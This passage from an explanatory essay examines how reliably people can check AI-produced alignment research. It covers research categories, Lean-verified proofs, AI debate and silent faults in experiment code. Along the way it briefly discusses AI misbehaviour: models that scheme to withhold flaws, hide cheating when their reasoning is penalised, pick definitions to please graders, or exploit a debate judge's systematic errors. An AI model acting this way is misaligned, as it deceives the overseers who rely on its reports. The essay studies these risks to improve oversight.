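This is about 3,000 times higher. Another hundred papers that assume the theory is true would leave it at 5%, so one good test of the theory would be worth more than all of them.

A shared weakness can come from the AIs, from biases common to human reviewers, or from methods used across a field. Some links between papers are obvious, as when two use the same interpretability technique, but others are harder to see. Papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become wrong at the same time.

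People could base the assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an AI chooses them, the assessment depends on that choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that some safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. These can only include dependencies somebody has thought of. Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, doesn't solve the problem either, because it breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument and has no good way of combining uncertain results that share a weakness.

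One reader objected that people already know AI research is unreliable and will discount it. They might value millions of AI papers only as much as thousands of human ones, so the main loss would be productivity rather than false confidence. This is probably true to some extent, and such discounting would make the problem less dangerous but remove much of the benefit of delegation. But discounting each paper separately doesn't fix the example. A reader who gave every paper half its weight (on a logarithmic scale) would still multiply the odds against scheming by 243 and put the chance of scheming at 0.4%, about a twelfth of what it should be. The reader has to discount the ten papers together, which requires suspecting that they share something.

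### Judgement in every step

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, was also the reader of *Alignment is not solved* who objected that judgement calls come up throughout research. He thinks nobody can separate them from the rest of the work and send them for review. An AI that writes the code for an experiment decides how to structure it, what to plot and which patterns are interesting enough to mention. A reviewer who sees only the finished chart doesn't know which charts the AI chose not to make. Independent groups of human researchers make different choices and criticise each other's. A field that relied on a few closely related models would lose much of that variety and criticism.

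Flaws in research done by AI do seem hard to detect from the final paper alone. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors looked for four kinds of methodological flaw in the work of AI research systems, including data leakage (test material slipping into the training data). Auditors given only the paper did about as well as guessing. Access to the logs and code raised their accuracy from 53.7% to 81.5%, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. This is partly good news, because the systems' choices leave traces that an AI can search with little human effort. But the auditors were looking for known kinds of flaw and still got almost one case in five wrong. Pfau also worries about errors that nobody has thought to look for.

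### What would test these claims

Wentworth's point about NP is a matter of logic, but most of the other premises are empirical. Testing them requires research tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't, or projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so that the model can't have seen the outcome.

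Experimenters could test whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones by collecting flawed work from both on the same questions, matching the flaws for seriousness, and showing the work to reviewers who don't know who wrote it. If reviewers caught the same share of each, the arguments about human approval and unfamiliar mistakes would be much weaker. Repeating the trial with versions of a model from before and after training on human ratings would show whether that training makes errors harder to spot.

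Experimenters could test the aggregation argument by giving people and AIs sets of studies that share a hidden assumption, on questions whose answers have since become known, and checking whether the participants' confidence matches how often they are right. They could settle Pfau's dispute with Leike by taking a finished project, rerunning it with one small decision changed each time, and counting how often the conclusion changes. If only a few decisions matter and reviewers can guess which, Leike's answer is a good one.

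Griffin's premise is only partly testable. Researchers can rank several alignment methods on one generation of models and see whether the ranking holds for the next. A long run of successes would be encouraging, but it can't include the first system that would be dangerous if the method failed. Experiments with experts and laypeople have a similar limit, because they require an expert who knows the right answer, and no human expert can fill that role for an argument beyond human understanding.

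## The view that it depends on the kind of work

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that people can check some kinds of alignment research much more reliably than others. He sorts research by whether people can check it with a number, with an experiment or proof, or only by thinking about it further.

Some research succeeds if a number improves, and he calls this "number-go-up" work. His standard example is lowering a model's error in predicting internet text. Much of the research on making AI more capable works this way, and alignment research also has numbers to improve, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task. A later example is the Anthropic Fellows project on ten alignment failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes AI agents that proposed training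 methods to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once.

In what Carlsmith calls "normal science", people have to ask whether the experiment was good, whether the explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts, as well as whether a number improved. He includes biology, physics, mathematics and a lot of experimental alignment research in this category. Betley and colleagues, for instance, found that models trained on insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without stopping it.

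Conceptual research is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof can settle it by the time they need to decide. Philosophy and predictions about the distant future are typical cases. Carlsmith's examples from alignment are Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about the problem, the first proposals for AI debate, attempts to define agency formally, and Google DeepMind's overall approach to safety.

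Whether work counts as conceptual research in this sense depends on how it can be checked, not on how much original thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also change category. For example, researchers could only argue about whether AIs would deceive their trainers until models became capable enough to experiment on.

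### Why experiments and proofs help

Carlsmith trusts the sciences more mainly because biologists and physicists have made clear progress and largely agree on what it consists of, while disagreements in philosophy and politics tend to persist. He attributes the difference to repeated contact with data and to formal methods such as proof. Fields that lack one or both seem to struggle. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists find it hard to settle disputes between theories that make no testable predictions. The comparison isn't conclusive, since brains and economies may be harder to understand.

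Experimental alignment research does unusually well by this standard. Researchers can inspect and alter any part of a model and repeat experiments at computer speed, without waiting for cells to grow as in biology. Carlsmith also expects companies to spend heavily on the checking problems that alignment shares with other sciences, because solving them would be profitable, but he worries that the solutions could come too late.

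He is less sure about conceptual research. AIs were already decent at philosophy when he wrote, and the immediate aim is only to match the best human researchers. Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which answers are right, so people might be able to train AI to meet their standard for good work. But in the cost model, the loss *L* comes from acting on a false conclusion, however well argued. A check that recognises good philosophy could still have a low *d* when it has to judge whether the conclusion is true.

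### Using checkable work to improve the rest

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using a great deal of it to find out which checking methods are effective. For example, suppose an AI's training data leaves out some recent results in string theory. Physicists from other specialities, who can't judge string theory well, could try to reproduce those results with the AI's help. The experimenters know the answers, so they can compare different forms of assistance by how often the physicists end up right.

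He suggests similar tests for areas closer to conceptual research. Developers could train a model only on text written before a certain date and compare its forecasts with what happened. Researchers could also build a simulation of a small civilisation, ask a model which policies would work in it, and run the simulation to check.

Other experiments would support process-focused checking, which judges the system that did the work. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty, they can train an AI on the easier level and see how it does on the harder one. The result is evidence about how the AI will behave at a third level, where people can't check its answers.

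Such experiments add a fixed amount of checking work and would measure *d* on tasks with known answers. The inference from those tasks to questions nobody has answered, such as whether a safety strategy is sound, is weak. How far the results carry over is itself a conceptual question. Carlsmith acknowledges that the experiments are harder to run in the areas most like conceptual alignment research, and that they may show that AI assistance doesn't help people much.

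He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. Deciding whether to rely on that AI would still be partly conceptual work, because someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

### Who chooses the number

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the field by the purpose of the work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what alignment is. Conceptual research improves that idea and works out how to achieve and measure alignment. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. He likens empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

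Benchmarks and other metrics are harder to classify, because researchers design them alongside their experiments. Cotton-Barratt says designing them is often the hardest part of the research. He still counts it as conceptual work, because he is interested in what AI will be able to take over and when. An AI that can run experiments on capabilities can probably run them on alignment too, using a benchmark that people supply. But researchers have no similarly clear signal of whether a new benchmark measures the right thing. He therefore thinks automated experiments may arrive well before automated conceptual research. Good benchmarks would then become more valuable, since there would be plenty of AI labour to improve scores on whatever metric people chose.

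This makes number-go-up research look harder to check than it does in Carlsmith's division. Reading a lower sycophancy score takes seconds only because somebody has already built the test and given others reason to trust it. Anthropic's figure of $22 an hour left out that work. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep setting the targets early in automation and AI to propose its own metrics later. If so, early successes will make checking look easier than it will be once people also have to check the metrics.

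Cotton-Barratt adds that developers could become better at building aligned systems than at measuring alignment. They might then get a worse system by picking the training method that scored best than by following their own judgement about training.

### One scale or several groups

A reader of Carlsmith's essay called his three groups an unnecessary distraction and argued that only one scale matters in practice, from progress that is easy to verify to progress that is hard to verify. People can judge an idea by its plausibility and its fit with what they already know, but some are far better at this than others. In the sciences, good judges can keep collecting evidence until the rest have to concede. Good judges in philosophy can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them gain seniority and hire others like themselves.

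Carlsmith agreed that the scale is what ultimately matters, but added that people also need to know what makes a task easy or hard to verify. He counts experimental feedback and formal methods among the most important factors. His answer is more useful than the scale alone because it suggests how to move a task along the scale.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes such a move for alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and unwanted behaviors in a model. Researchers would judge an auditing tool by how much it raises an AI auditor's success rate on a standard set of test models, most of them with deliberately planted flaws. When the post appeared, Anthropic's team had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, so they used it both to develop and to score the auditor.

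One critic objected that great science produces new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. The post's author replied that people with a real insight should solve a problem that nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they built a far more powerful bomb. Even if the author is right, somebody still has to judge whether the test models resemble the dangerous ones. The proposal makes each tool much easier to check, but that judgement remains hard.

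### Faults that nobody mentions

Conceptual mistakes also turn up in ordinary experimental work. Another reader of the essay had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. The reader suggested that one experiment rested on a wrong assumption about what it was measuring. Somebody has to think of this explanation before researchers can test it, but since they can then test it, it is still normal science by Carlsmith's definition.

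The same reader also gave the example of asking an AI whether a paper lacks an important idea. As with bugs in a program, people can usually confirm a gap that the AI names, but not its claim that nothing is missing. The reader had shown models an analysis containing a basic confusion, and the models sometimes failed to mention it.

An AI's verdict that a paper is sound may be weak evidence, and it reads the same whether the AI catches most flawed papers or only a few. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all papers are sound and the AI passes 90% of the sound ones. If it also catches 90% of the flawed ones, a paper that passes has a 90% chance of being sound. If it catches only 30% of them, the chance is 56%, barely above the 50% chance before the check.

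Carlsmith replied that, as long as the AI isn't scheming to withhold ideas, this resembles a problem companies already face in capabilities research. There, too, companies want AI to suggest things they haven't thought of, such as a more efficient model design, and they can check a suggestion once they have it. This is a good reason to expect progress on getting AIs to speak up, but a flaw that nobody mentions can do far more harm in safety work.

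### One paper, four checks

Labels such as "interpretability" or "empirical research" are too coarse to predict how much effort a check will take, because a single paper usually makes several kinds of claim. For example, an interpretability paper might report a pattern of activity that appears inside a model when the model lies, and conclude that developers could watch for the pattern to catch deceptive AI. The table splits this hypothetical paper into four parts, with invented figures for the effort needed to check each part and the chance that it is right if everything above it is right.

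| Part | What a reader needs to know | How to check it | Checking cost (hours) | Chance it is right after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Does the program do what the paper describes? | Read it and run tests | 2 | 99% |
| Measurement | Does the pattern appear with new lies and not with honest answers? | Repeat the experiment on new examples | 5 | 95% |
| Interpretation | Does the pattern reflect an intention to deceive, or just any false statement? | Try cases where the model says something false without meaning to deceive | 40 | 80% |
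| Safety claim | Would watching for it catch a more capable model? | Argue from weaker models, since a direct test may be unsafe | No clear limit | 60% |

After seven hours of checking, the chance that the code and the measurement are both right is 94%. A researcher who only wants to use the measurement in another experiment can stop there. The chance that all four parts are right is 45%. If AI made the checks on the code and the measurement perfect and instant, this would rise only to 48%, so much faster checks on the easy parts would do very little for a reader who needs the safety claim.

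*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* makes nearly the same distinction. It argues that people can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, and whether a tool is useful under a given threat model (an account of how AI might cause harm), as easily as in other fields. It considers only the last step unusually hard: judging whether the threat model is right and the work will reduce the danger. That seems broadly correct, but the first two judgments can be very difficult in other fields too. The two neurotransmitter figures, for example, came from an established science, and the trouble was in interpreting them.

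### Where the three views part

On Leike's view, checking should take much less effort than producing in all six kinds of work. Wentworth and Bowkis and colleagues would expect the important errors to survive a check that people can afford. Carlsmith's view implies that the answer depends on how much of each result an experiment or proof can settle. The three views therefore disagree about a different question in each kind of work:

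- **Theory:** once somebody has checked a proof, how much work remains to find out whether its definitions fit real AI systems?
- **Research code:** can people review AI-written code in less time than it would take them to write it, and still catch the errors that change a result?
- **Training methods:** does a better benchmark score show that a method fixed the problem, or do people need further tests that cost more than the method did?
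- **Safety evaluations:** can people establish that a test measures what it claims to measure for less than it costs to build the test?
- **Interpretability:** can experiments rule out a wrong explanation of a model's behaviour more cheaply than researchers can find the right one?
- **Governance analysis:** how much of a policy paper can a reader check without doing the analysis again?

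## Theory: does a checked proof settle the claim?

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which can take an expert weeks. With a proof assistant such as Lean, a computer can check it instead. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, a short list of axioms, or results it has already verified.

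For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines "*n* is even" to mean that *n* = *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. Given two even numbers, *r* + *r* and *s* + *s*, the author has to name a number that gives their sum when doubled. The number *r* + *s* works, because the ordinary rules of addition turn (*r* + *r*) + (*s* + *s*) into (*r* + *s*) + (*r* + *s*). The kernel would accept this proof but reject one that named *r* × *s* instead. A long proof consists of many steps of this size.

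The kernel does the same check whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the proof. Lean's users share the work of making sure that the kernel itself is correct, and that work doesn't grow with the number of proofs. Checking each new proof then takes some computer time and almost no human time. Someone should also check that the author hasn't added axioms or used "sorry", a keyword that tells Lean to accept a step without proof, but a script can look for both. In the cost model, *v* is close to zero and *d* is close to one, as long as the only errors that matter are invalid steps.

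Lean also strengthens one reply to Wentworth's halting example. People who ask for a proof that a program halts no longer have to follow the proof themselves, so they don't need to reject a good proof because it is hard to read.

Somebody still has to write the proof in Lean, but AI can now do much of that too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents' proof shows that speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean.

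### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, including them would raise the cost per family about elevenfold, to roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

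At prices like these, a proof in ordinary prose may cost more to check than to produce. At $100 an hour, an expert's week of reading costs $4,000. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models on mathematics, calls checking such proofs extremely labour-intensive. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, had presented ten other results on long-standing problems. They ran to 249 pages, but each came with a Lean proof that a computer can recheck, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes.

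About 42% of the October families came with a complete Lean proof, and some 216 did not. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. The day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. This is to be expected, since Lean's kernel rejects this kind of mistake. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the share with errors could be much higher, because hardly anyone can have read most of them closely in so short a time.

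AI proofs can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues list "compelling but false mathematical proofs" among the errors of current models, and cite the "Gödel Test" paper by Feldman and Karbasi (2025). First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, gave AI ten problems from specialised areas of research. The experts who set the problems had already solved them, but knowing one solution doesn't make it obvious whether a different one is right. OpenAI, which entered the challenge, wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

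Lean saves the most time when most attempts fail. Suppose a theorem takes a person 200 hours to prove and an AI succeeds once in ten attempts, which is close to OpenAI's rate of 372 in 4,000. Each attempt takes an hour of human time to set up. If an expert has to spend 20 hours reading every attempt, one success takes 210 hours and delegation isn't worthwhile. If Lean rejects the nine failures and the expert spends five hours checking that the proved theorem is the intended one, a success takes 15 hours.

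### Whether Lean has proved the right theorem

A person spends those five hours checking that the formal statement means what the informal one did. Lean can't do this, because its kernel confirms only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. This usually takes much less reading than checking the proof would, because only the statement and the definitions it depends on matter, and hundreds of pages of intermediate results can go unread.

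Small slips can change the meaning, however. Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, so by convention 2 − 3 is 0. On paper, if *x* − *y* = 0 then *x* = *y*, but the obvious translation of this into Lean is false. Other slips make a theorem too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a safety guarantee for a kind of AI system that can't exist. An AI that tries to please its graders might also choose a definition because it makes the proof work. People can prevent this by settling the exact statement, including its definitions, before the AI starts.

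For well-known problems, this check is mostly needed only once per statement, because any number of AI attempts can use a statement once mathematicians agree that it is right. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), many of them at Google DeepMind, have collected 2,615 mathematical statements in Lean under the name Formal Conjectures, including 1,029 open problems. Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 problems in one of its tests from this collection and had AI write formal statements for the other 18. Epoch AI reviewed those 18 statements, but its staff aren't Lean experts and acknowledge that there may be errors.

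Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%, so readers also need to know how much of a problem each theorem covers. Checking that a theorem matches the intended claim will often be harder in alignment, because theorems there tend to come with new definitions. There is then no agreed statement to compare them with, and someone has to repeat the check for each theorem.

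### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A correct theorem can also come with a faulty explanation. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a flawed proof into Lean. The theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The written proof instead factored it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 when *x* is 0. ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a working Lean proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct.

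Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step bounds the derivatives of one function by those of another. The written version needs four more orders of derivative on one side than on the other, while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

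The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But another researcher might borrow the four-derivative step for a new proof, believing that Lean had checked it. ChatGPT found this mismatch in under three and a half minutes, although the researchers had already told it which step they suspected. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Like the undecidability of the halting problem, this result concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI mistranslates ordinary texts.

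Mathematicians also want a proof to teach them something. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes several mathematicians who believe that the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper is correct but have learned little from it. Learning little from a proof would be a bigger loss for alignment researchers than it may seem, because they often want to know what would happen if one of a theorem's assumptions were only roughly true, and a readable proof shows where each assumption matters.

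### Choosing what to define

A theorem can match the claim in its paper and still be about the wrong property. In *AI alignment is neither solvable nor sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that "aligned" can mean following instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and that these can conflict. A proof that a system follows instructions doesn't show that it serves anyone's interests.

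The definition also has to specify whether an AI's alignment depends on the consequences of what it does. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its developers would probably have been delighted. If transformers later did severe harm, a definition based on consequences would classify that AI as misaligned in retrospect, while one based on the developers' intentions at the time would not. Lean could check proofs about either definition, but people have to decide which one they care about.

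### A theorem about debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. They proved that if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial-time calculations can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time is what "quickly" means in the definition of NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A judge who saw only one side's argument could confirm answers only to problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

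The proof turns each problem into a game. Computer scientists already knew that every problem in PSPACE can take the form

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\,\cdots\;\varphi(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The question is whether there is a value of *x*₁ such that, for every value of *x*₂, there is a value of *x*₃, and so on, that makes the formula φ true. Each variable is either true or false. One debater argues for "yes" and chooses the "there is" variables, while the other argues for "no" and chooses the "for every" variables. The judge only has to check whether φ is true for the values they chose, however many other combinations there are. The "yes" debater wins if it is true, and the "no" debater wins if it is false. The debater arguing for the right answer can always win, whatever values the other chooses.

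A game with three variables shows why the debaters have to play well. Suppose φ is true when at least one of *x* and *y* is true, and *y* differs from *z*. The "yes" debater chooses *x*, the "no" debater chooses *y*, and the "yes" debater then chooses *z*. The right answer is "yes", because the "yes" debater can make *x* true, wait for *y* and choose the opposite value for *z*. But if the "yes" debater makes *x* false, the "no" debater can make the formula false by making *y* false too, and the judge then gives the wrong answer without making a mistake.

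Lean could certify the mathematics, but the claim that debate would help people supervise real AI systems depends on other things as well.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Every PSPACE problem can become a game of this kind | Lean |
| The debater on the right side can always win | Lean |
| The judge's last step takes polynomial time | Lean |
| The formal definitions match the ones in the paper | Someone who knows both Lean and the theory reads them |
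| Trained AIs play well enough | Experiments on questions with known answers |
| Judges make no errors that a debater can exploit | Experiments with human judges |
| Questions about AI safety can become games of this kind | Mostly argument |

Optimal play is a very strong assumption. Finding the best move in these games can be as hard as solving the original PSPACE problem, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Real debaters would therefore have to manage with good but imperfect moves, and the theorem doesn't cover how often the right side wins when both debaters play that way.

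The judge in the theorem also never misreads the final position. If a human judge slipped at random 1% of the time, the verdict would be wrong about 1% of the time. A systematic error is far more damaging, because a debater can aim for it. Suppose the debater on the wrong side makes ten choices between two moves, and the other has only one good reply each time. The first debater can then steer the game to any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, endings. If the judge always misjudges the same 1% of endings, and these are scattered at random, the chance that none of the 1,024 is among them is

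$$0.99^{1024}\approx 0.00003$$

A debater who knew the judge's weaknesses would therefore almost always win when arguing the wrong side. This could happen without deliberate sabotage, because training rewards each debater for persuading the judge. Real debates may be less fragile, since the debater arguing the right side will often have several good replies and can avoid positions that the judge finds confusing.

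It is also unclear whether the important questions can be put in the form that debate requires. "Is this model scheming?" isn't stated as a formula, so somebody has to break it into claims simple enough for a judge to decide. Even then, debate would have trouble combining uncertain results that share a weakness.

A proof that a particular model is safe would remove the need for judges, but Großmann collects several results showing why such a proof may be hard or impossible to get. One is that checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP. For designs able to run any program, it is impossible in general. But these are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, and they don't rule out proofs about a restricted system or a narrow property. Anyone who uses a pessimistic theorem also has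 to check whether its assumptions fit the systems they care about.

### How far this favours delegation

Leike's view holds up very well for the proof itself. A machine can confirm a proof that few people can follow, which takes almost no human time, and reading the statement should usually still take less work than finding the proof. Wentworth's point that checking is hard when it has to cover every possible input applies much less here, because a proof can cover infinitely many inputs and AI can supply the proof. It still applies to the search for gaps in a definition, since nobody can supply a certificate that a definition leaves nothing out.

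Bowkis and colleagues classify proving a theorem as a crisp task, so OpenAI's results are also compatible with their view. They would expect the important errors to be in the definitions, the assumptions and how people use the theorem. Carlsmith's view fits the evidence best, because what a proof can settle has become very easy to check and the rest has not. But OpenAI's results come from mathematics, where people have mostly agreed on the definitions for decades, so they are weak evidence of how well researchers would catch a bad definition in alignment.

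Researchers could use the roughly 216 families without Lean proofs to test how well experts judge a paper's correctness by reading it. Experts could record how long they spent on each paper and whether they think it is correct. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs, and mathematicians could then compare these with the experts' verdicts. They would have to check whether the AI had fixed errors in a written proof without saying so while translating it into Lean, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial. Otherwise, they would count some faulty papers as correct.

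A test closer to alignment would use theory papers with faults planted in the statements rather than the proofs. One paper might have assumptions that contradict each other, and another might use a definition of deception that leaves out true statements meant to mislead. Lean would still accept every proof. Experimenters could then count how many faults alignment researchers found and how many hours they took, with and without AI critics. If researchers caught nearly all the faults in a small fraction of the time needed to develop the theory, it would be worth delegating the definitions as well as the proofs.

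Testing whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real systems is separate from checking its proof. For debate, experimenters could train AIs to argue for wrong answers to questions with known answers, and measure how often the AIs convince human judges as they get stronger at debating. This would take far more time and money than running Lean on the proof, and the results might not hold for the next generation of models.

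## Research code: does review use up the time saved?

Unlike a theorem, experiment code rarely comes with a complete specification of what it has to do. Programmers usually write tests that run part of the program and compare the output with an expected value, but these only cover mistakes somebody thought of.

Before relying on an experiment, a reader needs to know that the code runs and that it does what the write-up describes, with the same data, settings and scoring. The reader also needs to rule out silent faults, which are mistakes that change the numbers without raising an error. Finding out whether the code runs takes minutes, while comparing it with the write-up requires reading both carefully. Checking for silent faults takes longest, because the checker doesn't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find.

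### A leak that passes every test

Suppose a team wants to know whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic. An AI agent writes 200 questions, words each one in five ways, shuffles the 1,000 prompts, and puts 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. About 99.8% of the test prompts then have at least one rewording in the training set. The agent's tests check that the script runs, that both sets are the right size and that no prompt appears in both. They all pass, because the last test only detects identical prompts.

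The rate of sycophantic answers falls from 40% to 15% on the test set, but it would have fallen only to 35% on new questions. Nobody is suspicious, because a good method might achieve about 15%. The team writes that it tested the model on prompts that weren't used in training, which is literally true.

Someone reading the code could find the leak in two lines, where the script rewords the questions before dividing them. But they have to know why the order matters, and the two lines may be among several thousand.

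The checker can also rerun the code on a case with a known answer. They flip a coin for each of the 200 questions to decide whether all five of its wordings are labelled "A" or "B", then train the model to give the label. Nothing in a new question predicts the coin flip, so a sound experiment should score about 50%. The leaky one will score much higher, because the model has memorised the labels. However, if the checker flips a separate coin for each of the 1,000 prompts, a rewording no longer reveals the label and the test misses the leak. The check is therefore reliable only if somebody suspects that the rewordings are causing a leak.

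A third option is for someone else to reimplement the experiment from its description. If the description says "we divided the questions", the new code will probably keep all wordings of each question together, and the two results will disagree. But the new code will contain the same leak if the description says "we divided the prompts at random".

The table gives invented costs for an experiment that would take a person 40 hours to program.

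| Check | Human time (hours) | Does it find this leak? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's tests | 0.1 | No | Anything the agent didn't think of |
| Read the code | 5 | If the reader notices the order of two steps | Faults spread across several files |
| Rerun with coin-flip labels | 3, then less than 1 on similar projects | If there is one coin per question | Faults in the scoring of real answers |
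| A person reimplements it | 30 | If the description is right | Errors in the description |
| Another AI reimplements it | 2 | If the description is right | Errors in the description, and mistakes both AIs make |

Reading the code and running the coin-flip check take eight hours. With *a* = 1, *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9, as in the cost model's main example, each good result then takes about 20 hours, half as long as doing the work by hand. Adding a human reimplementation raises this to 87 hours. These totals are somewhat too high, because people can often repair faulty code instead of discarding it. Review uses up the time saved only if it includes something close to redoing the work.

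AI can do some of the reading. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, AI auditors with access to the code and logs caught 83% of the projects with data leakage and wrongly flagged 22% of the projects without leakage.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers found silent faults in statistical analyses by reading and running the code. Some analyses had loaded their data in reverse date order or dropped observations without warning. Others had assumed 365 trading days a year when there are about 252. Human reviewers hadn't raised these problems. The AI and human findings overlapped little, so using both kinds of review may be more useful than using either alone.

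*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a scientific software project in which an agent implemented a model from a published description and tended to copy the description's mistakes. People found this fault by deliberately trying to break the code and by testing it extensively, after automated checks alone had failed to reveal it.

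### Silent faults in real experiments

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a silent fault in an experiment on whether an AI critic improves the tests for AI-written code. When model replies reached a length limit, the software cut them off and recorded them as ordinary rejections. This affected one arm more than the other, so it could have produced a convincing difference by itself. Automatic checks had already caught three other silent faults, but they missed this one because nothing crashed. The experimenters then added a check that raises an error whenever a reply reaches the limit. The check took some work to add, but it takes almost no effort to run in later experiments.

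Safety researchers have had similar problems. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports each model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. In March 2026, METR described a mistake it had recently fixed in the statistical model behind these figures. The fix lowered recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. A mistake like this is hard to notice because the wrong figures look reasonable, and it also distorts the trend over time.

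Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes another fault, which affected the training of three Claude models before anyone noticed. A technical error exposed about 8% of the models' written reasoning to the scoring used in training. Baker and colleagues found that penalising such reasoning can hide a model's cheating.

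A fair comparison for AI-written code is human code with its usual errors. *scicode-lint* (2026) cites an estimate that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis almost certainly contains at least one error that changes its output, and adds that scientists who write code rarely get an expert to review it.

### How much code people still review

The best evidence on review at scale comes from commercial software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging) per engineer within a year. Developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After adjusting for company-wide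 changes, He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, but the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

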